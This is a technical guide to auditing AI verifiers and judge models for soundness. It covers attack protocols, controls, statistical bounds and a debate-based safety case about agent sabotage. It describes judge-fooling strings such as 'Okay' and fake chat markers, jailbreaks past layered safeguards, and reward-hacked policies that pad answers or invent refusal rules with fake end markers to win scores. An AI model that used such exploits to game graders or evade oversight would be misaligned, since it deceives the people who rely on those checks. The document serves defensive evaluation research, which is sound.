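When a verifier accepts a correct answer that was mislabeled as wrong, the attack appears to have succeeded, so label errors pile up among the apparent exploits. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for strings that fool a grading model called Omni-Judge and found 526 candidates, but 491 contained the right answer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had a language model write incorrect bug fixes that would still pass the tests. When the model could not see the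 true fix, 31% of its passing patches turned out to be the true fix. The auditor should check apparent exploits by hand, all of them if possible. If many are correct answers, the labels are unreliable and the number of exploits means little.

### 3. Freeze everything that affects the verdict

A verifier's verdict depends on its prompt, the program that extracts the answer, the number of votes and the acceptance threshold, as well as on its network. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correctly rewritten answers. If engineers freeze only the network, they can keep improving the rest, but the result then applies to a system that nobody will use. Freezing everything avoids this but leaves known bugs in place until step 8.

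A verifier that only gives scores, like the one in Kirchner and colleagues' game, needs a threshold before the attack starts. The auditor can choose the score that 95% of correct solutions reach on separate problems. This also fixes completeness, so nobody can make the verifier look sound by making it reject more. The auditor also needs to split the problems so that attackers practise on one part and the final count uses the other.

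From here on, only the attacker may adapt, as in Anil and colleagues' tests. To check that the verifier stays fixed, the auditor runs it on the same few hundred recorded solutions at the start and end of the attack. If the verdicts differ by more than the verifier's randomness would explain, something has changed.

### 4. Run a positive control

A failed attack is evidence only if the attack could have succeeded. In a positive control, someone plants a known flaw in a copy of the verifier, and the attackers try to find it without knowing what it is. Lyu and colleagues did this with their judge that accepts every unboxed answer, and the policy began to exploit the flaw after about 300 accepted samples. At the study's usual number of answers per step, that is about one answer in 130. The control doesn't show whether the same attack would find a much rarer flaw.

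It is best to plant several flaws of varying difficulty, from a missing last line to a rare arithmetic slip, and to report which ones the attack found. If it misses an easy flaw, the attack itself probably has a bug. The harder flaws show how subtle a flaw the attack can find. Each planted flaw requires another attack run. If the attack misses one that real attackers could plausibly find, the auditor should lengthen the run or change the attacker before attacking the real verifier.

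Controls like this expose weak attacks. Li and colleagues tested a grader called General-Verifier with strings they had found on other models. The strings fooled it on less than 4% of problems in each of four sets, and on almost none in a set of competition problems. Strings that imitated chat-format markers then fooled it on 32% of the same competition problems.

Controls also catch ordinary bugs. One of Rajan's scripts for replaying exploits applied only the parts of each patch that fitted, then ran the tests anyway. The tests could therefore reject a partial exploit even if they would accept the complete one.

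A negative control takes little extra work. The auditor runs the same attack against a verifier that only compares the final answer with the key. Any success against this verifier comes from a mistake in the labels or the counting.

### 5. Start with fixed probes and best-of-n

The simplest attack is a list of strings known to fool verifiers, such as a lone opening brace, which an auditor can try in minutes. A more thorough attack edits correct solutions, for example by swapping two quantities or changing a unit, so that each is wrong in a known way.

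Rajan tested the graders of 40 scientific tasks with such edits, corrupting correct outputs to make 780 wrong versions. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. An AI agent had up to an hour per task to trick graders from the same benchmark. It finished 61 tasks and got nothing past their graders, which included four of those five. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites another audit, in which the verifiers released with a mathematics benchmark accepted all 127 invalid constructions that applied to them.

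Software engineers call this kind of testing fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built pairs of verifiers, one with typical bugs and one stricter, and searched for answers that only the buggy one accepted. A search that used only the reward found an exploit in the arithmetic verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all 100. Ray had planted the bugs and written the answer templates, so real flaws will usually take longer to find.

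A verifier can also reject wrong answers without detecting their errors. One validator that Ray tested rejected all 80 wrong inputs only because it could not parse any of them. The auditor should include correct answers in the same format. If the verifier rejects those as well, the test measured how it handles the format.

The auditor can also use best-of-n, sampling n wrong answers per problem from an ordinary model and checking whether the verifier accepts the one it scores highest. This takes n scorings per problem and almost no tuning. If a verifier accepted 0.5% of wrong answers at random, it would accept at least one of 64 on about 27% of problems (1 − 0.995⁶⁴). Real verifiers' mistakes tend to be concentrated on some problems, so the true figure is usually lower.

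A verifier's mistakes in ranking answers can also give early warning of trouble in training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. One of their verifiers checked only that the reasons were sufficient, so it did not penalize superfluous ones. Before training, it scored the worse of two explanations higher 20.8% of the time. Models trained against it learned to pad their explanations. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

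### 6. Train fresh adversaries

Fixed probes test only the attacks somebody has thought of, and best-of-n sampling tests only what an ordinary model writes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier of reasoning steps that resisted gradient attacks but could still be exploited in reinforcement learning. The next step is therefore to train new adversaries that each differ from the co-trained one in at least one respect.

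| Choice | What speaks for it | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting model, new random seed | Reveals how much the earlier result owed to luck | Shares the old adversary's blind spots |
| Different model family | Makes different mistakes | May write less naturally for this verifier |
| Larger model | Can write subtler errors | More computing |
| Reward only for wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Keeps pushing the adversary towards exploits | Gives no direction if the verifier rejects everything at first |
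| Reward for the verifier's score alone | Resembles ordinary training against the verifier | The adversary may simply solve the problems |
| Access to the true answer | The adversary knows what to avoid and can defend its own natural mistakes | Some real attackers will not have it |

The choice of attacking model can matter a great deal. Rajan found exploits in 22.4% of 49 programming tasks with an older model, and in 57.8% with a newer one given the same prompt. Repeating a run also helps. The newer model found exploits in 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, but in 35 different tasks overall.

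Trying a second kind of attack may expose more weaknesses than running the first kind for longer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked filters that protect a language model from harmful requests. A genetic search, which recombines and mutates earlier attempts, got 3% of requests past the best filter. A model that rewrote its own prompts got 19% past it with a thirtieth of the genetic search's budget.

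Compute use starts to climb when the auditor trains an adversary. Lyu and colleagues needed about 242 GPU hours for 46 runs and their preparation, even with a small policy. If the adversary's success rate is still rising when training stops, or never exceeds that of best-of-n, the auditor should suspect that the adversary is too weak rather than credit the verifier.

### 7. Search directly and bring in people

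Direct search looks for individual messages that fool the verifier, without training a model to write them. Li and colleagues built strings piece by piece from words a judge model considered likely, kept the most promising beginnings, and tested which strings changed the verdict. One string they found was the single word "Okay". A 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it in place of a solution for between 50% and 87% of the problems in each of four sets.

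The same work shows why a list of known strings is not enough. Omni-Judge almost never accepted any of the ten strings that Zhao and colleagues published. Yet on at least 96% of problems in three of the four sets, it accepted one or more of the strings the search had found on other models. In these tests, each string replaced the whole solution. When Li and colleagues instead added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, which is closer to what a prover might submit, the average acceptance rate was 58.1%.

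Searching for text that fools the verifier takes many queries and often finds text that works on only one problem, so auditors should test each success on other problems. The search is faster if auditors can see the verifier's scores. It makes sense to show them the scores even if outsiders will see only verdicts, since a patient outsider might eventually find the same exploit.

Human experts are the most expensive attackers. An audit of a mathematics verifier benefits from both mathematics teachers, who know which mistakes look right, and people who attack models for a living, who know which kinds of text models overrate. The builders' own staff need less briefing but have a reason to stop early, so at least some of the attackers should be independent and earn more for finding an exploit than for finding none. If the experts quickly find an exploit that the programs missed, the auditor returns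 to step 6 and trains an adversary that starts with examples of it. If they find nothing, the auditor can give them a copy of the verifier with a planted flaw to see whether they notice it.

### 8. Repair, then retest with other attacks

The builders now retrain or patch the verifier using some of the exploits, while the auditor keeps the rest secret to test whether the repair works on attacks it did not cover. Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge on strings that had fooled it, and its false-acceptance rate on that family of strings fell from 99.1% to 0.0%, but the rate on a separate family stayed at about 32%. A repair that drew evenly on nine kinds of trick lowered the rate on the separate family to 10.0%, and the rate was 12.3% on 3,954 strings from a new search. The auditor should therefore hold back whole kinds of attack, not a random sample of every kind.

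Holding attacks back makes the repair worse, because the builders learn from fewer examples. They can use the held-back attacks after the retest, but the auditor then needs new secret ones for the next round. The repaired verifier also needs at least one adversary trained from scratch, because the old ones trained against its predecessor. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports a similar retest. An agent had learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated code, which made the judge accept wrong results. After a style check was added, retraining showed no further hacking. Such a retest is stronger if the second agent starts from a different model.

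A repair can also fail by making the verifier reject correct answers. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits it had found, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the true fix. A second model judged that tests from one run had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The auditor has to attack the repaired verifier and measure its completeness again, even if the builders or their models believe the repair worked.

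### Checks on the attacks

Carlini and colleagues collected checks that would have exposed faulty tests of image classifiers. They call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. With some changes, several of the checks also work for verifiers.

A larger budget should never lower an attacker's success. With best-of-n, this is guaranteed if the auditor adds new draws to the old ones, since the highest score among 128 answers is at least as high as the highest among the first 64. If success falls, either the code is wrong or the verifier's scores are partly random. If the scores are random, the auditor should score the chosen answer again, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, since a policy can lose a working exploit with further training. Keeping the saved version that did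 best on the practice problems mostly restores the guarantee.

Another check is to double the attack's budget until its success rate stops rising. For one image defence, the builders had reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues cut this to 26% with larger steps, to 20% with 50 iterations and to 10% with 250, after which more iterations made no difference. Running the attack three times on each image brought accuracy to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack brought it to zero. A plateau is therefore evidence about one attack only. It is even weaker evidence with text, because a policy can make no visible progress for a hundred steps and then find an exploit.

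An unrestricted attack on an image classifier must succeed, since the attacker can replace the cat with a picture of a truck. This check doesn't work unchanged for text, because a prover can already write anything and a sound verifier would still reject every wrong answer. The nearest equivalent is to let the attacker change the problem as well. If the attacker can swap the question about Shawna's father for one whose answer is 36, the verifier should accept the attacker's solution about as often as any other correct solution. If the audit still records a failed attack, the attack or the software around it is at fault.

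An attacker with more information should do at least as well as a blind one. Rajan's results fit this, since the newer model broke 57.8% of tasks when it could see part of the true fix and 32.0% when it could not. In image work, a blind attack that beats an informed one usually means that the gradient is misleading. With text, it can also happen because gradient attacks are unreliable or because the extra information distracts the model. The auditor can repair this check by letting the informed attacker also try the blind attacker's method and keep the better result. It also helps to compare the attacks problem by problem, because the informed attack has missed something wherever only the blind one succeeds, even if the informed attack has the higher average.

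When a check fails, the safest first assumption is that the attack is broken. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that Sabre's builders had an explanation for why their multi-step attacks did not beat single-step ones. An explanation like that needs a separate experiment to test whether it is correct.

### Attacking a debate role by role

A debate has more parts to attack, and the auditor has to decide which of them may respond. The judge stays frozen throughout.

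| New attacker | Honest opponent | What the attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Defender who earns reward for winning with wrong answers | Critic, frozen | Whether the debate, as people will use it, accepts wrong answers |
| The same | Critic, retrained in response | Whether training can produce a critic that beats this defender |
| The same | None, because the critic stays silent | How well the judge does alone |
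| Critic who earns reward for defeating correct answers | Defender, frozen | How often correct answers lose |
| The same | Defender, retrained in response | Whether an honest defender can learn to withstand this critic |
| Defender and critic who share a reward for wrong answers that win | None | Whether a dishonest pair can fool the judge |

The frozen critic is the right opponent if nobody will retrain it in use. The attacker then trains last, which is the strictest test of the finished system. If the critic is retrained against the attacker, the critic trains last instead. This is closer to the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, which is only that some critic beats each dishonest defender. Retraining the critic roughly doubles the compute needed, and the critic must not learn from correct answers that it would not have in use. Retraining both sides repeatedly would recreate the training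 game, including all the ways exploits can stay hidden in it.

Suppose a new defender gets the judge to accept 36 as the father's age, and still wins after the critic has retrained. The auditor can then write the critic's reply by hand, pointing out that 5 times 9 is 45. If the judge now rejects the solution, the weakness is in the critic, which could not find or explain the error. If the judge still accepts the solution, the judge has a flaw that no critic of this kind is likely to fix.

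Attacks by a new critic measure completeness, but they also matter for soundness. If a critic can persuade the judge to reject correct answers, the builders may be tempted to make the judge ignore critics, and it would then miss real objections. The usual definition of soundness for debate assumes an honest critic, so it doesn't cover a dishonest prover paired with a dishonest critic. That pair is worth testing when one network plays both roles, because the two could then fail together.

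No published audit seems to have attacked a trained debate in all these ways. The closest evidence comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who attacked seven safeguards for language models one at a time and then all together. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to be useful, more attacks got past the complete system than would be expected from the separate results. A debate is a different kind of system, but this finding is a reason to attack the judge and critic together rather than infer the result from testing each separately.

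### Cost, and audits that never end

Much of this testing is cheap. Rajan spent about 14 dollars on model calls to attack and check the 49 programming tasks, and Ray's tests needed no graphics processor. Trained adversaries and human experts cost far more. A team that will use the verifier as the reward for one training run with a known policy can reasonably stop after step 5, provided it measures exposure and monitors the run. Stopping there is not reasonable for a public service, because attackers can take as long as they like. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day, so the attack budget for a public service should cover at least that much computation.

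The more serious objection is that there is always another attack. Engineers building SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tried a few quick attacks on a sample of 100 tasks and broke 23. The objection is right if the goal is to show that no exploit exists, and no amount of testing will answer it.

Most users only need to know whether the verifier is good enough for a particular use. They can set a tolerable failure rate and an attack budget in advance. The audit ends when the attacks push the failure rate above that limit or the budget runs out. It should not end because the attackers have run out of ideas, since a verifier could then pass because its attackers were unimaginative. The result can go out of date, so a new generation of models is a good reason to repeat step 6, although the labels, controls and fixed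 probes can stay the same.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A tutoring service wants to show students only solutions the small verifier accepts. The verifier's builders report that it accepted 1% of the wrong solutions from the co-trained sneaky prover. The service will tolerate the verifier accepting wrong solutions on at most 5% of problems.

| Step | What the auditors do | Result |
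|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Assume that anyone can practise on a copy of the verifier, then submit one solution per problem. Only the final answer counts | A limit of 50 problems in 1,000 |
| 2. Labels | Use an answer key for 2,000 problems and have teachers solve 200 of them again | The key is wrong on 3 of the 200, so the auditors will check every success by hand |
| 3. Freeze | Set the threshold so that the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions. Keep 1,000 problems for the final count | 500 recorded solutions get the same verdicts on replay |
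| 4. Positive control | Plant two flaws in copies: accepting any solution without a final line, and accepting wrong conversions of hours to minutes | The attack finds the first in 90 steps but misses the second in 300. With the true answers, it finds the second in 700 |
| 5. Probes and best-of-n | Try 40 strings, ten kinds of edit and the best of 64 wrong solutions | The strings fail. The edits work on 20 problems and best-of-64 on 31 |
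| 6. Fresh adversaries | Train two for 1,000 steps each, one from the old model family and one from another that sees the true answers | They succeed on 24 and 112 problems |
| 7. Search and people | Allow 500 queries per problem, and pay four teachers for 20 hours each | Search succeeds on 67 problems. The teachers find a trick with mixed units that works on 58 |
| 8. Repair and retest | Retrain on exploits from steps 5 and 6, and hold back those from step 7 | The second adversary's old solutions now work on 9 problems, but the teachers' trick still works on 51 |

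The positive control showed that, in the planned 300 steps, the adversaries would have missed a flaw that students might well find by chance. The auditors therefore lengthened the runs to 1,000 steps and gave one adversary the answers.

Before the repair, at least one attack succeeded on 180 problems. A check by hand removed nine whose "wrong" answer was correct in another form, leaving 171, or 17.1%. This total is far less than the sum of the counts for each attack because many attacks worked on the same problems. The combined figure is the right one for this threat, since an outsider with a copy of the verifier can try every known trick and submit the one that works. The builders' 1% may also have been accurate for their own adversary.

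After the repair, the auditors train one more adversary, from a third model family. It succeeds on 73 problems, and the check by hand confirms all of them. The verifier now accepts 92% of correct solutions, down from 95%. The verifier has improved, but the adversary's 7.3% success rate is above the limit even before the auditors count any other attack, so the service keeps a person in the loop. If the builders want to use the teachers' trick in a second repair, the auditors will have to find new attacks to hold back.

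## How to turn attack results into a soundness estimate

In the invented audit of the tutoring service, one adversary succeeded on 24 of 1,000 problems before the repair, another on 112, and at least one attack worked on 171. Soundness concerns every possible attack, so none of these counts measures it. They can still support a useful claim if the auditor explains what each one measures, how much chance could have affected it and how hard the attackers tried.

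### Two rates

An audit should report two rates. The first is the average false-acceptance rate under one attacker, which is the share of that attacker's wrong answers that the verifier accepts. It suits a verifier that will face one known prover submitting a single answer to each question. The second is the share of questions on which any attack succeeded, and it suits a public service such as the tutoring one. An average over several attackers suits neither case, because adding a weak attacker lowers it without improving the verifier.

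The two rates can be far apart. Imagine three verifiers that each accept 1% of an attacker's wrong answers. Verifier A has a 1% chance of accepting any wrong answer to any question. Verifier B accepts every wrong answer to one question in a hundred and no others. Verifier C's chance varies, and is close to zero for most questions but high for a few. The share of questions broken then depends on the number of attempts:

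| Attempts per question | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1% | 37% |

An auditor who makes one attempt per question cannot tell these verifiers apart and may also misjudge which attack is stronger. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two jailbreaks against GPT-4.1 mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The jailbreak that makes small random changes to a prompt did worse on a single attempt but had overtaken the other by the 15th attempt.

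Both rates have to come from answers written to fool the verifier. One detector that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well (AUC 0.93) but blocked none of the attacked prompts.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose an attacker makes 3,000 independent attempts and the verifier rejects them all. If the true acceptance rate is p, the chance of n rejections in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

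p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 3,000 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. A single success would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of attempts, or 0.16% in this case.

The bound holds only for this attacker and for questions from the same source, and it requires independent attempts. If the attacker made ten attempts on each of 300 questions, the auditor has 300 independent questions and can conclude only that ten such attempts per question would fool the verifier on at most about 1% of questions from that source.

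For a trained adversary, the number of training runs often matters more than the number of answers. All 3,000 answers may come from one policy that happened to miss an exploit, and a run with a new random seed might find it. If five separate runs all fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next run succeeds. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 failed runs. One failed co-trained adversary is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound, and these bounds don't cover other kinds of attacker, which might do better.

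Choosing which result to report weakens the evidence further. Suppose builders have five versions of a verifier, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and test each with 1,000 attempts. There is a 90% chance that at least one version will show no failures. If they report that version, they need to test it again on new questions.

### Repeated attempts and optimisation pressure

Even a success rate of 0.1% per attempt gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts, just as it would against a verifier with proven soundness. The clean result from 3,000 attempts therefore cannot rule out that a user who tries 1,000 times would usually get a wrong answer accepted. To keep the chance of a success in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the rate per attempt must be below about 1 in 100,000. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 attempts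 without a success.

Attackers who can see the verifier's scores do better with best-of-n than by guessing repeatedly. The usual formula for the KL divergence between the answers that best-of-n selects and the policy's ordinary ones is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 for n = 10, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. The error matters for verifiers that only accept or reject, because all accepted answers tie. If the verifier accepts a share a of the samples, the divergence cannot exceed ln(1/a), however large n is. If it accepts half, the limit is 0.7, but the formula gives 5.9 for a thousand samples.

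The divergence limits how rare an exploit can be at the start of training if the attack is to learn to use it regularly. A policy that initially writes an exploit once in a million answers has to diverge by about ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, before it uses the exploit nearly every time. If a failed adversary diverged by only 5, it could not have reached that point with any exploit it initially wrote less than about once in 150 answers. Best-of-n would need about two million draws to reach a divergence of 13.5, the low end of the range Wang measured for a trained policy that had partly fooled its judge. However, a large divergence does not prove that the search was thorough, because a policy can also diverge by changing its style.

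The practice of plotting results against divergence goes back at least to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers against the imitations using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The gold-standard score first rose with the square root of the divergence and then declined, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Gao and his co-authors also varied the amount of training data, but found no equally clean law for its effect. Builders therefore cannot predict from dataset size how much pressure a verifier will withstand, and have to measure it.

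### Success against attack budget

Attack results are most informative as a curve showing the share of questions on which the attacker has fooled the verifier after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, or after each stage of training. Readers can then see whether the success rate had levelled off when the budget ran out.

Feng and colleagues show how to extend such a curve. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With many attempts, the share of questions still unbroken then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many questions are very hard to break. This gives a simple rule for going from n attempts to N:

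unbroken after N = unbroken after n × (n/N)^α.

Verifier C in the table has an α of 0.1. After 100 attempts, 78% of its questions are unbroken, so the rule predicts 62% after 1,000, which is close to the true 63%. In tests on jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. But under a beta distribution every question breaks eventually, so a good fit cannot show that any question is safe.

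If no attack has succeeded yet, the auditor can measure how close the verifier came to accepting each wrong answer, for example by running it many times on that answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this idea to predict rare harmful replies in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability p that each query draws out the behaviour, then fitted a line through the ten highest values on a transformed scale. On that line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

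Suppose the wrong answer most likely to be accepted has a 0.1% chance of acceptance in a sample of 100, and a 1% chance in a sample of 1,000. If p is that chance, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in sample size, p will be about 5% for 10,000 answers and 13% for 100,000. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts can warn of a problem, but they are too rough to certify a rate.

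Extrapolation is reasonable when the attacker, verifier and source of questions stay the same and the forecast does not go much beyond the range over which such methods have been tested, which is about a tenfold increase for the first method and at most a thousandfold for the second. The auditor can check the fit by using the first tenth of the attempts to predict the results of the rest. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt, and acknowledge that real ones may.

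The curve's predictions can fail when someone finds a new exploit, because the attacker then starts writing different answers. Suppose an attacker has broken 37% of the questions in 1,000 attempts each, and the curve predicts 50% after 10,000. If someone then discovers an odd phrase that the verifier always accepts, the attacker can break every remaining question on the next attempt. The earlier attempts would have given no warning of this. The curve predicts only what more of the same attack would achieve, so its forecast is closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

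### False rejections

A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, so a false-acceptance rate means little without the false-rejection rate at the same threshold. Both rates have to be measured on the complete system. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts, although the estimate from testing the safeguards separately was 60%.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off for a verifier that learns to check reasoning one step at a time. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject every step it is unsure about. They construct cases in which allowing one more false acceptance over the whole learning process eliminates an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. Real verifiers may not face such extreme trade-offs, but results at several thresholds would show a buyer how many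 more false rejections come with a little more soundness.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows which answers are wrong. On open-ended tasks, researchers often get their labels from a stronger model, and an attack that fools the verifier may fool that model as well.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b score answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some of the small judges gave only a score, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by copying the large model's. The researchers then trained three policies for up to 1,200 steps with a small judge's score as the reward, and had the large judge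 score the policies' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

The policies earned the top mark or close to it from judges that gave only a score, while the large judge's scores fell, a clear case of reward hacking. When the judges were reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the large judge's scores rose too. Anyone who saw only those scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

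Liu and colleagues then read the answers. When asked for an essay on personal habits, one policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, inserted a fake marker for the end of its response and praised its own refusal. They found the same strategy throughout the 100 answers they inspected. Warning the large judge about the strategy in its instructions did not help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. In a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, even though the policy was built on a small Llama model.

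Agreement with the reference on ordinary answers had not predicted these results. The largest judge without reasoning agreed with the reference slightly more than the smallest of these reasoning judges (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect). Reasoning judges that had not copied the reference's reasoning scored 85.1 and 86.0, and policies trained against them fooled only the small judges. A plausible explanation is that copying the reasoning also passed on its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge also learned to fool the large one.

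Extrapolating from a budget curve can also fail. The large judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a forecast from the first 500 steps would have missed most of the increase.

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and the reference judge also approves nine in ten of those, the measured false-acceptance rate will be about 1%. More trials only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong figure. Where no answer key exists, people should at least read a random sample of the accepted answers. If a sample of 100 contains no visible errors, the share of all accepted answers with visible errors is below about 3% at 95% confidence, though this doesn't count errors that the readers overlook.

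### Soundness for a training reward

Developers who use a verifier only as a reward need less soundness than most other users, because they know which policy the verifier will score. They can also monitor the training run and test the final model separately.

The strongest evidence that imperfect soundness is enough for this purpose comes from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions, using twelve models in turn as the verifier, and had three frontier models grade the results. Qwen models trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as the verifier scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best verifier in each comparison. They gained 95% of the available improvement, and Gemma's grading cost 98.8% less than that of the frontier graders.

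A verifier that agreed better with the frontier graders did not always train a better policy. GPT oss 20B agreed with the graders more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but on one set of medical questions, a policy trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46. Very poor verifiers did cause harm. LFM2 24B agreed with the graders only about half the time, and the smallest policy trained with it ended up writing replies of about one token.

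An earlier experiment helps to explain this tolerance. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code and, with probability p, reversed every test result for a group of attempts at the same problem. A reversal turns the learning signal into its opposite, so the average signal is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At 20% noise, it still points the right way and is 60% as strong. The trained model's score stayed within one point of the clean result up to that level, although the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points. At 40% noise, the score dropped substantially.

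Exploits are more dangerous than random errors because the verifier accepts them every time, and each acceptance pushes the policy in the same direction. A verifier with an overall error rate of 0.1% can ruin a training run if a single trick causes those errors and the policy finds it. The coding experiment drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem, so the model had no persistent exploit to find.

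The September experiments with cheap verifiers did use real models, whose errors can be persistent, but Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. They evaluated policies of at most 8 billion parameters after about 50 or 100 training steps, whereas the policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b needed 700 or more. On the legal and financial questions, answers grew almost to the length limit with every verifier, and nobody established whether the extra text was useful. The graders were also language models and may share the verifiers' biases. These results justify using a cheap verifier for a short, monitored run with an independent test at the end, but they provide little evidence about a long run in which the verifier is the only check.

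### Soundness for an output filter

When a verifier decides which answers reach users, the important number is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It depends on the prover as well as the verifier. If a share q of the prover's answers is correct, f is the false-acceptance rate and r is the false-rejection rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + q(1 − r)].

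With f = 1% and r = 5%, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong if the prover is right half the time. On harder problems, where the prover is right only 1% of the time, 51% of the answers the same verifier accepts are wrong. An accurate prover can therefore make a weak verifier look reliable, as Zhou's bound on the gap between acceptance and accuracy also implies, and the weakness then appears on the harder problems, where people most need the verifier.

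Balcan and colleagues point out that a false rejection often requires only another attempt, while a false acceptance can lead later steps to build on an error. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeated filtering turns a generator that rarely finds the next correct step into a reliable one, with an error rate that depends on the verifier's false acceptances. Each retry also gives the generator another chance to produce an exploit, so f must be small compared with the chance that an attempt is correct.

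If attackers can submit answers, a high proportion of honest answers no longer offers protection. The operator then needs to estimate the share of questions on which at least one attack fools the verifier within a realistic budget.

### Soundness as a premise in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here a soundness estimate has to carry the most weight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate and then have to defend four claims:

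1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by adopting any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

A co-trained critic that stops finding successful attacks is evidence that training has settled. Showing that the verifier cannot be fooled takes much more evidence, because training may have settled in a state where the critic and the defender are both missing better strategies. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. They want an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the debaters are not passing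 up large rewards. Their suggestions include freezing the defender while continuing to train the critic, to see whether the defender's reward falls, and using best-of-n with a trusted model to estimate what a longer search would find. Both resemble steps in an audit, but Buhl and colleagues expect that new methods for examining a model's internals will also be necessary.

The second claim depends partly on the judges, whose random errors should average out over training but whose systematic errors will not. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human judgement on mathematical questions with known answers, but acknowledge that the result may not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown.

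For the fourth claim, the developers assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, and ask how many harmful actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, so it makes 10 errors per run on average, and sabotage takes 30 harmful actions. If errors were independent, fewer than one run in a million would contain 30. But an agent that chose when to err could make 30 errors in one run and none in the next two, with the same average rate. So besides limiting the average false-acceptance rate, the developers need to limit errors within each run and prevent the runs from coordinating, which is why the sketch has them reset the agent's data centre after each run.

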